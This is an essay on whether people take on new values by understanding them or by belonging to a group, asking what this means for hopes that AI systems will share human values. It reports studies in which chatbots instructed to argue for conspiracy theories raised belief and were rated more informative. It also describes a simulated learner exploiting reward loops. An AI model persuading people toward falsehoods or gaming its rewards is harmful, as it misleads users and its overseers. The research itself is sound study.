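# Whether people adopt new values by understanding them or by belonging to those who hold them

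## The question, its terms and the argument that depends on it

People sometimes come to hold values they once found foreign or wrong. Examples include religious converts, some recruits to extremist movements, and some officials and anthropologists who spend years among the people they went to govern or study. Some scholars think newcomers adopt a group's values because they come to understand them and find them convincing. Others think newcomers grow attached to the group's members, want their approval, and adopt their values as a result. A third view is that understanding and attachment play different roles in the same process. The answer matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system might understand human values very well without needing human company.

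The case of Adrianne Black, whom the public then knew as Derek, shows how hard the accounts are to separate. Black grew up in a leading family of the American white nationalist movement. Her father founded Stormfront, the movement's main website, and she was giving national interviews for the cause at ten. In 2010 she enrolled at New College of Florida, where many students were strongly committed to social justice. Three years later she publicly renounced white nationalism, and has campaigned against it since.

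A natural reading of her change of mind is that insight caused it. In the email that announced it, which the Southern Poverty Law Center (2013) published, Black described "a gradual awakening process" and called the movement's arguments "principally flawed." She later recalled that she would cite a dozen studies on race and IQ, and her friends would answer with 150 newer and better ones and explain the statistics. She would then drop that claim and fall back on the next, until after a year or two she had none left.

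The same events can also be told as a story about friendship. When students discovered who Black was, most of the campus shunned her. The Forward reported that she received no social invitations after that until a fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, asked her to the Shabbat dinners he hosted for Jews and non-Jews. In WNYC's *How A Rising Star Of White Nationalism Broke Free From The Movement*, Black attends the weekly dinners before she rethinks her beliefs.

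Black's own account gives a role to both understanding and belonging. In *I Was a White Nationalist*, Black (2024) wrote that she came to see the arguments about IQ, race and crime as false, but that she could have those conversations only with someone who already mattered to her. By her account, loving her new community while causing it pain opened her to the evidence. If that is right, affection came before persuasion, but it may have got her to listen without itself persuading her.

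### Adopting a value and understanding one

Adopting a value means coming to hold it as one's own, so that it guides choices even when nobody is watching. A person who recites a creed at meetings and ignores it at home has not adopted it. Black's change looks like adoption, since she lost close family ties over it and it has lasted more than a decade.

"Understanding" is a looser word that covers at least three abilities. The first is describing what others value accurately, in terms they would accept. The second is knowing why they value it and what they would count as an objection. The third is seeing things as they do, so that a fasting rule, for example, looks like a relief and not a burden. A person can have any of these abilities without agreeing. Leakage is the supposed tendency for understanding a set of values to turn into holding them.

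In Black's story, one friend came to understand Black's beliefs without adopting them. After listening to Black for months, the friend could recite the beliefs as well as Black could, but still thought them wrong on every level.

Evidence about one of these abilities is not evidence about the others. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective makes people better at judging what that person thinks or feels. Participants guessed emotions from faces, distinguished lies from truths and predicted a spouse's preferences. Perspective taking made them rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate, and overall their accuracy if anything fell slightly. About two thirds of the people surveyed beforehand had expected it to help. Asking the other person did improve accuracy.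 So a study in which participants imagine a group's outlook can't show what happens to people who describe that outlook correctly.

People who accurately portray an opposing position are also not always the ones who move toward it. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 participants, mostly students, argue either their own side or the opposite side of a divisive policy question. Some wrote statements alone and others debated by anonymous chat. Part of their pay depended on arguing well and on convincing judges that they sincerely held the position. Participants who argued the opposite side moved toward it, by 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.51 after debating, and some of the movement remained two to six weeks later. But the judges' ratings of authenticity did not predict who moved. Gamba and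 colleagues suspect that preparing and reflecting caused the movement, regardless of how well participants performed. The result gives leakage only modest support, because a shift toward moderation counted as movement, and a person who goes from strong to mild support for a law has not adopted the opponents' values.

### Belonging, reward and influence

The rival explanation starts from people's need for relationships. In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) argued that people have a pervasive drive to form and keep a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. They need frequent, pleasant contact with a few others within a stable bond of mutual concern. Friendly strangers don't satisfy the drive, and neither does constant contact with people one dislikes. It weakens once a person has enough relationships, and a new bond can in time replace a lost one. Baumeister and Leary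 imagined a young man with no family or close friends who is content because he has thrown himself into a radical political movement. For him, giving up the movement's ideas could mean giving up every relationship he has.

Social reward is approval, warmth, status or acceptance that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. A need to belong could shape values through social reward, because contact feels good, isolation hurts, and people learn to do whatever brings contact and prevents isolation. Newcomers to a group learn in this way many times a day.

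Groups also influence people independently of reward, because other people's opinions are evidence. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) named the two routes in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is accepting what others say or do as evidence about reality, as when a traveller follows the crowd to the baggage carousel. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, as when a teenager takes up smoking so that friends will accept him.

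Their experiment shows normative influence with the information held constant. Students judged which of three lines matched a fourth while seeing answers they believed came from three other students. These answers were often unanimous and plainly wrong. In the two conditions compared here, students answered by pressing a button behind a partition. In one condition, they had also heard that they formed a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Although every error hurt their group's chances, these students followed the false majority 12.5 times on average, compared with 5.9 times for students who had heard nothing about a group. Seven of the fifteen students in the group condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others, and nobody in the other condition did.

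Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two influences usually occur together. They also counted a person's expectations of himself as a source of normative influence, and suggested that these draw their strength from approval the person won earlier, for instance from parents. This complicates the definition of value adoption. A value that guides someone in an empty room is that person's own, but it may still have come from approval, and it may still run on self-approval. (Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, has proposed an innate signal of this sort, "Approval Reward", which fires even when the approval is imagined.)

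The social psychologist Herbert Kelman drew a finer distinction among three processes, which he tested in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958). He restated them in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). The table illustrates them with the example of a student who moves into a house of vegetarians.

| Process | Why the person accepts the influence | When the new behaviour appears | The student |
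|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval | When the influencer can observe it | Skips meat at home and orders a burger across town |
| Identification | To keep a relationship that is part of who the person is | When that relationship is on the person's mind | Gives up meat as "one of the house" and drifts back after losing touch |
| Internalization | Because the new behaviour fits values the person already holds | When those values bear on the matter | Already cared about animal suffering and stays vegetarian alone |

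Compliance is close to normative influence, and internalization resembles informational influence in that both depend on the influencer's credibility. Identification is harder to match to either. Kelman added it because of cases like those at issue here. He had started with a simple contrast between public conformity and private acceptance, but found that "true believer" conversions and so-called brainwashing fitted neither category. These people's beliefs had really changed, but remained poorly integrated with their other values and dependent on outside support.

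Internalization in this sense requires existing values that the new value can fit. Black arrived at college thinking of herself as someone who followed evidence and rejected nobody for who they were. If her friends showed her that white nationalism violated both commitments, she brought one part of her outlook into line with the rest rather than adopting a wholly foreign one.

### Going native, conversion, radicalization and the problem of selection

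Most of the human evidence comes from three kinds of case. In going native, an outsider who came to study, govern or watch a group ends up sharing its outlook and loyalties. The phrase is colonial in origin. Wall's encyclopedia entry *Going Native* traces it to encounters between Europeans and indigenous peoples and applies it to the desire to identify with native culture and be immersed in it. Conversion is giving up one ordered view of the world for another. The word usually refers to religion, and scholars reserve it for a radical change that is not easily reversed.

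Radicalization means coming to support political violence (cognitive radicalization) or to take part in it (behavioural radicalization). Peace Science Digest's *Researching the Causes of Radicalization and Violent Extremism* summarizes a 2020 review of 148 empirical articles. The review sorted causes into push factors such as repression and poverty, pull factors that make a group attractive, and personal factors such as personality and mental health. This scheme doesn't help much in deciding whether understanding or belonging explains radicalization, because ideology and group belonging both count as pull factors.

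All three kinds of case have a selection problem. People who come near a group differ from people who stay away, and some of them lean toward its values before they meet a member. By Black's account, white nationalist recruits often arrived with milder versions of the movement's racism. Her father wanted people who began sentences with "I'm not a racist, but…". If a researcher finds that the members who know a movement's doctrine best are also the most committed, knowledge may have produced the commitment, or people who were already sympathetic may have read more. A finding that committed members have more friends in the movement has the same weakness, since sympathetic people would make friends there more easily. Earlier sympathy alone could produce either pattern.

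Selection continues after people arrive, because visitors who dislike what they find go home. The people still present after five years would therefore look like adopters even if none of them had changed. The problem with "going native" is partly one of definition, because Wall's version of the term already includes a wish to belong. Research on radicalization is limited on the factors that would help most, the personal ones that set recruits apart from otherwise similar people who never joined. These appeared in 39% of the articles in the 2020 review, against 57% for push factors.

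The solution is to study people who did not choose their side or group. Gamba and colleagues assigned participants to a side at random, so an earlier leaning can't explain why those who argued the opposite side moved further. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a church or a militia for ten years, but history offers some rough substitutes. According to Wall, colonists captured in wartime by aboriginal groups in North America often got over their terror and settled contentedly among their captors. They had not chosen to join, although some may have had a say in whether to stay.

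### The argument in premises

The hope that an AI system might come to share human values by understanding them can draw on this human evidence. The following argument is a reconstruction and not any one author's wording:

1. Some people who come to understand a group's values come to hold them.
2. Their understanding is the cause.
3. The same cause would act in an AI system that understood human values.
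4. So such a system would tend to hold human values.

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have defended a more cautious version of this argument. They reason that since some people come to care about things such as the welfare of animals, some real learning process must produce that care, and researchers should find out how it works. Their advice is compatible with any account of the process, while the argument above depends on one particular account.

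Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but it is weak because it gives no rate. Published stories are also mostly about people who changed. Black, for example, has written a memoir, and the friend who understood her but stayed unmoved is a supporting character in it.

Defenders of the belonging view attack premise 2. They can accept that converts and recruits understand the values they adopt, often in detail, but they hold that this understanding comes with membership and does not cause the change. Black reports that among white nationalists, learning the arguments was how a newcomer earned a place. If attachment and approval cause the change, premise 3 cannot extend it to a machine that desires neither. The conclusion might still be true, since an AI system could acquire human values in some other way, such as direct training, but the human cases would no longer be a reason to expect it. Selection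 also threatens premise 2, even without any appeal to the need to belong.

On a mixed view, understanding changes people's values, but only when affection has made them willing to change. If that is right, premise 2 is roughly true of human beings, but premise 3 fails for a system in which nothing does what affection does in people.

The argument can also fail by using "understand" in two senses. An AI system that describes human values accurately has one of the three abilities, but the human cases that look most like leakage involve people who also grasped the reasons from the inside and saw the world as the group did. Unless accurate description alone changes people, premises 2 and 3 are about different kinds of understanding. The phrase "human values" is also a problem, because a system that understood all of them would understand white nationalism too. If understanding were enough, it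 would pull the system toward Black's old convictions as well as her new ones.

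## The view that understanding changes values

People who think understanding changes values hold that values rest partly on reasons, that some reasons are better than others, and that people who fully grasp good reasons tend to accept them. They don't claim that every outlook attracts those who study it. Their answer to the problem of white nationalism is that close study should put people off, because its case depends on false claims about IQ and crime. On this reading, Black left the movement because she finally understood what was wrong with its arguments.

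Values also depend on what people notice. The philosopher James Rachels argued in "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" that modern meat production makes animals suffer greatly, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to cause that suffering. Many meat eaters already agree that serious suffering needs a serious justification, but they may not know what happens on factory farms, or may never have connected it with the meat they eat. Once they make the connection, they don't need to be rewarded for caring, because they have extended a value they already held. This is close to what Kelman called internalization.

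Many people say their own values changed because they came to understand something new. The primatologist Jane Goodall says she became a vegetarian after reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, and some religious converts say that reading brought them to their faith. People can read a book without joining a group, so these cases seem to count against the belonging view. But memory is weak evidence of what caused a change, and readers who weren't changed by a book rarely talk about it. Critics add that people often produce moral arguments only afterwards, to justify conclusions they would have reached anyway. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) used a controlled experiment to test whether moral arguments have an effect.

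### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

The three researchers disagreed about what they would find. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy substantially less meat after a class on the subject. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

The study included 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read Rachels's essay, could watch an optional film with factory farm footage, and debated the argument for 50 minutes. The researchers could not fully randomize the groups, but students could not have known in advance which topic their group would get.

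About a week later, students answered an anonymous questionnaire. In the meat groups, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a rough proxy for meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The drop lasted at least several weeks and came from many students cutting back a little. The receipts showed only one student who clearly stopped buying meat.

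Receipts are better evidence of adopted values than questionnaires, because students bought these meals with no teacher present. But some of the results fit poorly with the idea that students grasped an argument, accepted its conclusion and acted on it. Students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical bought only slightly less meat than those who did not (a correlation of −0.13). The researchers gave out $10 meal vouchers, and in each group about 10% of the students who redeemed them chose a vegetarian or vegan item, although few students used the vouchers. Every teaching assistant who led a meat group was a vegetarian, so students may have been following their example.

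Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with teaching assistants who mostly ate meat. This time 730 students in three courses all read and discussed the essay, and about half also saw the film in class. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases, while it barely changed among 226 students outside the courses. The assistant's diet made little difference, with meat falling from 30% to 23% of purchases among students with vegetarian assistants and from 28% to 23% among the others.

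The film had no detectable effect on opinions. It may have affected behaviour more, since meat fell to 21% of purchases among students who saw it and to 25% among those who only read and talked. There were so few receipts that the drop in the groups without the film was only just statistically significant.

The pandemic stopped the researchers from following students for longer, but they summarize an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who tracked 215 economics students for a full academic year. Some had a lesson of about 55 minutes on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. One lesson can evidently change what students buy for weeks or months, but that falls short of adopting a lasting value.

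### Arguments with an AI system

A conversation with a chatbot comes closer to separating the effect of ideas from the effect of company, because the person gains no friend and joins no group. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used such conversations to challenge a common explanation of belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists hold that people believe these theories because doing so meets needs, such as for certainty or a place in a group. If so, evidence alone should do little to change their minds.

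Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's language model, which the researchers had instructed to rebut each person's evidence. Others talked with it about an unrelated subject. The conversations took about eight minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

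In the original analysis, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the treated believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers followed up after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound. The effect was smaller for people who said the theory was central to their view of the world, and was about 6 points for those who gave it the highest level of importance.

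These figures predate a correction. In 2026 the journal Science issued an expression of concern because the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described and the public dataset had problems. The researchers' corrected release, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, includes 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still shows a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

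The chatbot might have changed minds by being polite and attentive, so the researchers next varied what it did. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people. Belief still fell when the chatbot offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when participants knew it was trying to change their minds. The only version with no detectable effect was the one in which the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without giving any counterevidence.

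In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI system and others that they were talking to an expert. They also gave some of the chatbots a more human style of conversation. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones. Neither the label nor the conversational style made a significant difference to these reductions.

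The method also works on beliefs that mark political loyalty. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 presidential election. Some talked with a chatbot that tailored its case to their information, and others talked with one that tailored it to their values. Both conversations reduced belief in the fraud claim more than a bare statement that it was false, and their effects did not differ significantly. The participants who had been most convinced of fraud changed the most.

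The closest result to a change in values concerns antisemitism. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a chatbot argued against theories deeply rooted in religious and ethnic hostility. According to Rand's summary, *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, the study involved 1,224 people who endorsed such a theory. The conversations reduced that belief, and participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews became more favourable towards them. For some of these people, hostility seems to have depended partly on false beliefs, as the understanding view would predict.

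### Whether social cues explain the results

Defenders of the belonging view can object that neither a class nor a chatbot delivers content alone. Students in a seminar may want to please the teacher, and they can see their classmates' reactions. In the second meat study, the share of students who anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced their pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Students whose assistants had identified themselves as vegetarian also ended up more critical of eating meat than students whose assistants had said they were not vegetarian.

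People also respond to social cues from chatbots. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports researchers' finding that the more conversational a chatbot is, the more users trust it, even when it is wrong. Political loyalty matters too. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), a chatbot changes fewer minds when people think it is politically biased.

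*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the objection. Participants, about 550 in the main comparison, discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Some knew it was a chatbot, while others thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The researchers gave the chatbot the same instructions either way. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those who knew it was a chatbot and by 13.8 points among those who thought it was a person. This conflicts with Boissin and colleagues' finding. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots and are especially wary of them about health.

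So who seems to be speaking can matter a good deal. But Ballot and colleagues' participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap. Trusting a neutral source more is a case of informational influence, because the listener is judging how good the evidence is and need not want the speaker's friendship. The analysis is correlational, though, so participants may have rated the speaker as neutral because they had already come to agree.

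A better reply to the objection comes from cases where the social cue and the argument conflicted. Some students in the second meat study knew that their assistant ate meat, and they still became more critical of eating it. If they had only been copying the assistant, their views should have stayed the same or become less critical. The failed chatbot is also useful evidence, because it could use any means of persuasion except counterevidence and had no effect.

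These results make it hard to argue that people adopt new values only by belonging to a group. They don't show that content alone would persuade a person with no social motives, since every participant had experienced approval and disapproval throughout their life. None of these studies compared the effect of a proposal's content with the effect of a group's endorsement of it, as experiments on party loyalty do.

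### Being persuaded and understanding

All of this is evidence that reasons can persuade people, but the understanding view needs more than that, because a person can be persuaded without understanding anything better. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for debunking. Participants also rated the chatbots that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that debunked them.

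This is a problem for anyone who expects good reasons to persuade people because they are good. The truth did have some advantages. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of the false arguments. Chatbots also became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to give only accurate information. This suggests people respond to how strong the evidence seems, which usually helps when the evidence is honest, but they can still come away misled and feel better informed.

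Most of these studies are also about facts or single issues. Someone who stops believing that an election was stolen may keep every political value they had before. The meat classes did deal with a moral question, but students only had to consider one argument, and many could accept it by extending a concern for suffering that they already had. The questionnaires measured whether students thought eating meat was wrong, not how well they could explain a vegetarian's outlook. By contrast, a person who joins a strict religious community takes on a set of linked values about family, work, money and the body, some of which may conflict with what they believed before.

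The stronger claim is that people who accurately understand a whole value system tend to adopt it. This is hard to test, partly because its defenders can dismiss counterexamples. If someone can explain a religion in detail but remains an atheist, a defender can say that this person hasn't fully understood it. The claim then becomes true by definition and predicts nothing. To test it, researchers need a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on whether the person agrees.

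The ideological Turing test can help check this view, because judges rate how convincingly people argue for a position they reject. If understanding a position accurately moves people toward it, those who argue for it most convincingly should move furthest, but they did not in Gamba and colleagues' experiment.

That is weak evidence against the stronger claim, because it comes from one small experiment and a good mimic may sound authentic after learning a group's slogans and tone without seeing why anyone would live by its values. The result fits better with the more modest claim that looking for the other side's best reasons can persuade people. A stronger test would randomly assign people to learn an unfamiliar outlook in depth, check their understanding with those who hold it, and measure their private choices months later.

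Philosophers provide some evidence about people with a much deeper understanding. More than half of the teaching assistants in the first meat study were vegetarians, while receipts from the second suggested that only about 4% of students were. Their training may have changed them, or philosophy may attract people who already worry about such questions. Other comparisons give the view less support. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad but, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues note, they report eating it at about the same rate. In earlier research, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on measures that included giving to charity, donating blood and stealing library books.

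Most of the teaching assistants in the second meat study were doctoral students in philosophy who knew Rachels's argument well enough to lead discussions of it. Their students bought less meat after 50 minutes on the subject, but most of the assistants still ate meat. Some may have thought the argument failed, while others may have accepted it and kept eating meat anyway, as many of the professors seem to do.

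## The view that belonging and social reward change values

Defenders of the belonging view can explain why some philosophers teach the argument for vegetarianism and still eat meat. They think people mostly learn what to want from those whose acceptance they seek, and reading an essay by Rachels doesn't change whose acceptance they seek. On their account, people are born wanting acceptance, approval teaches them which acts bring it, and eventually those acts feel worth doing for their own sake. People can usually give reasons for their values, but they often find those reasons after they have become attached to the values.

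### A basic need for acceptance

Baumeister and Leary thought the need to belong could be almost as compelling as the need for food, and they listed nine tests for a fundamental motive. It should operate in all but adverse conditions, stir emotion, direct thinking, and prompt people to satisfy it, and they should suffer when they can't. Everyone should have it, and it should not derive from another motive. It should also affect many kinds of behaviour and help explain patterns in history and society. Their hypothesis would fail if, for example, many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation.

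Some of the evidence for this view avoids the selection problem, because researchers decided who joined which group. In the Robbers Cave study, Sherif and colleagues randomly divided boys who had never met into groups. The boys soon became strongly loyal to their groups, and the groups became bitter opponents. When the researchers combined the groups and gave them shared goals, the boys adapted quickly, although the old hostility made this harder. In other experiments, people favoured members of their own group even when a lottery had decided who belonged to it.

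People also resist losing relationships. When a training group is due to end on a fixed date, its members promise each other reunions, but few take place. Baumeister and Leary conceded that this part of their case was weaker because researchers can't ethically break up important relationships as an experiment.

None of this yet explains why people adopt new values, because a boy can be loyal to his group without adopting any. Baumeister and Leary partly explained how belonging could change values when they noted that people need approval to form and keep bonds.

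### How approval could become a value

Suppose a man who has always thrown things away moves into a commune whose members hate waste. The belonging view explains his change in five steps:

1. He mends a coat, and the others praise him.
2. The praise feels good, partly because it promises acceptance.
3. He mends more things.
4. He starts to enjoy the praise in advance, while he is still sewing.
5. He feels pleased with himself when he mends something alone, and ashamed when he throws something out.

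The first three steps are ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a reward makes the act before it more likely. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* offers two reasons why evolution would have made approval a reward. First, learning from other people's reactions is safer and faster than learning from the consequences of one's acts. A child who is scolded for picking poisonous mushrooms can learn to avoid them without eating one, and a farmer whose neighbour frowns at his technique can change it without waiting a year for the crop to fail. Second, a good reputation was among the most valuable things a person could have when people owned little else.

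According to the paper, people can learn reliably from approval only if the interests of those giving it roughly match their own, since a rival could praise bad farming. Approval can teach whatever the approving people want. This helps the belonging view explain why some people adopt terrible values, which is a problem for the understanding view.

The last two steps are harder to explain. If praise were all that kept the man mending, he should stop soon after leaving the commune. Adam Smith thought people had a second motive besides the wish for praise. In a passage that Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, quote at length, he wrote that nature also gave man "a desire of being what ought to be approved of". Someone with only the first desire would try to look fit for society, while the second made people anxious to be really fit for it. A man with Smith's second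 desire would be ashamed of waste that nobody could discover. (Byrnes's Approval Reward is a modern proposal about what drives such self-approval.)

Theriault and colleagues describe a motive between wanting praise and having a value of one's own. Their "sense of should" is a felt obligation to do what others expect, without hoping for a reward, as when someone stifles a cough in a quiet hallway. They argue that brains use energy to deal with events they failed to predict, and that defying other people's expectations makes those people harder to predict. People therefore learn to feel anxious about defying expectations, even when nobody would punish them.

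The "sense of should" could keep the man mending for as long as he lives among people who expect it. But Theriault and colleagues distinguish it from moral obligation, which can make a person defy expectations, for example by telling a painful truth. By that standard, the man has adopted the commune's value only if he would go on mending among people who found it ridiculous. The theory also only partly supports the belonging view, because it explains some conformity by a need for predictability instead of a wish for acceptance.

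### A simulated learner whose caregiver leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a computer model of how approval could keep working after the approving person has gone. Their learner stores the social rewards it receives from a caregiver and uses them to train an internal model that predicts the reward for any action in any situation. When the caregiver is absent, the internal model's predictions serve as the reward. The learner tries to maximize its total utility over time, with later rewards counting slightly less, where utility at each step is:

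U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is reward from the environment, Rₛ is social reward from the caregiver, and Rᵢ is the reward the internal model generates. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the internal reward replaces the social reward when the caregiver is absent.

In the main task, the learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and turning carries none. When the learner reaches the green square, the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 and the environment gives nothing. If the green square is four steps away, the trip brings a total penalty of 0.18 and a reward of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.22, ignoring the discount on later rewards. Without the caregiver or an internal model, the same trip is a net loss of 0.18, so the learner does better by staying put. If the internal model has correctly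 learned to give a reward of 0.4 for the green square, the trip is again worth 0.22.

In the simulations, the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and the ordinary learner's performance quickly fell to zero. The learner with an internal model kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn new skills alone. After training with one obstacle, it practised on grids with five, using only its internal rewards, and did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning. In another task, a second agent could reach its goal only if the learner moved a boulder out of its path, and the caregiver rewarded the learner only when that agent reached the goal. The learner with an internal model kept helping after the caregiver left.

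When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the learner too little feedback, training its internal model on a twelfth of the data, it earned more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often. It had found loops that the faulty model rewarded. For example, if the model wrongly gave 0.2 for entering an ordinary square, the learner would lose 0.09 and gain 0.2 by stepping off and back on, so it would keep doing it. A person could similarly pick up a group's habits of congratulating itself without adopting its purposes.

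This is an early model, and its results come from simulations of simple tasks. The simulations show that approval could produce lasting goals, but they can't show that people's values form this way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also assume the need for approval by building social reward into the learner's utility. Their simulated caregiver rewards only the final outcome, while parents and friends also praise useful steps. A learner praised for a step such as moving boulders might mistake it for the goal.

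### Whether agreement works as a reward

Brain-imaging researchers have looked for signs that people find agreeing with others rewarding. In *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate the attractiveness of faces, then showed them what they believed was a group's rating. When they rated the faces again, their ratings moved toward the group's. According to the review *The neuroscience of social conformity*, disagreement with the group raised activity in a region that processes conflict and lowered it in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting rewards. This pattern resembles the signal the brain produces when a reward is smaller than expected. The larger the signal, the more people later changed their ratings.

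Later experiments gave this idea some support. According to *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, became more active both when people received a song they wanted and when two expert reviewers shared their taste. Klucharev and Shestakova (2012), in *Neurological signatures of social influence*, reported that people conformed less after magnetic stimulation reduced activity in part of the frontal cortex. This is stronger evidence than a scan because the researchers changed the brain activity themselves.

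But findings about individual differences can be fragile. In *An fMRI study on the neural correlates of social conformity*, people's brain responses to disagreement seemed to predict how much they conformed, until the researchers removed one unusual participant and the link disappeared.

A learning signal also needn't come from wanting acceptance. People could treat a group's rating of a face as evidence of how attractive it is, and correct their own rating when it differs, without caring what the group thinks of them. *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Participants made visual judgments and exchanged advice with human and computer partners. According to AZoLifeSciences' *LMU researchers show how the brain distinguishes between various social influences* (2022), participants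 who were unsure moved toward their partner's answer whether they thought the partner was a human or a computer. They also reciprocated agreement, conforming more to partners who had confirmed their answers, but only when they believed those partners were human.

The most direct test of agreement as a reward went against the belonging view. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, had 359 people gamble online in groups of three. Each person chose between two shapes, then saw what both shapes paid and what the other two players had picked. Since everyone saw the payoffs, the others' choices gave no useful information about which shape to pick. Even so, people were more likely to repeat a losing choice if both other players had made it than if neither had.

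To find out why, the researchers added background colours that appeared with particular combinations of winning, losing, agreement and disagreement. If agreement feels good in the way money does, people should come to like the colours that appear with it. The 119 people analysed in the first experiment came to like the colours that appeared with winning money, but agreement made no detectable difference. A model in which people copied others explained their choices better than one in which agreement was rewarding. The second experiment showed the same pattern, even when the researchers framed the game more prosocially.

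This counts against the five-step account, because people may copy a group without finding agreement rewarding, but it is not decisive. Even money had only a small effect on how much people liked the colours, so the experiment could easily have missed a weaker effect of agreement. Seeing two strangers pick the same shape is also very different from winning the approval of a parent or a friend.

### Whether following norms is a motive of its own

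If people can conform without seeking a reward, following norms might be a basic motive rather than a product of the need to belong. The philosopher Daniel Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, distinguishes several ways a rule can exist in someone's mind. A driver who slows down only to avoid a ticket follows an incentivized norm, and will speed up when the police have gone. A person with an internalized norm obeys it as an end in itself. An avowed norm is one a person deliberately chooses, such as writing in a journal every day. People can also know a rule without any motive to follow it, as a scholar may know the norms of ancient Sparta.

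The scholar of Sparta is a useful example for the belonging view because the scholar has studied Spartan values for years and understands them without having adopted them. But the example is an illustration, not a finding, and it doesn't show what a person would need besides knowledge to adopt a value.

Kelly describes four possible sources for the motivating force of internalized norms. The force may come from basic emotions such as anger and shame. It may come from a wider set of motives, including desires and the urge to imitate that appears early in childhood. It may be built from simpler feelings of pleasantness and unpleasantness, an approach that includes the work of Theriault and colleagues. Or the motive to follow norms may itself be basic and not depend on any other motive.

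Kelly doesn't choose between these explanations, but which one is right matters to the belonging view. If people follow norms out of shame or fear of rejection, the need for acceptance could explain why they adopt them. If they follow norms through imitation, as Mauter and Liljeholm's results suggest, or from a separate motive, they could take on a group's norms without much wanting its members to like them. They would still be learning from other people, but a lonely person would not necessarily learn faster than a contented one.

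### Party labels and the reasons people give

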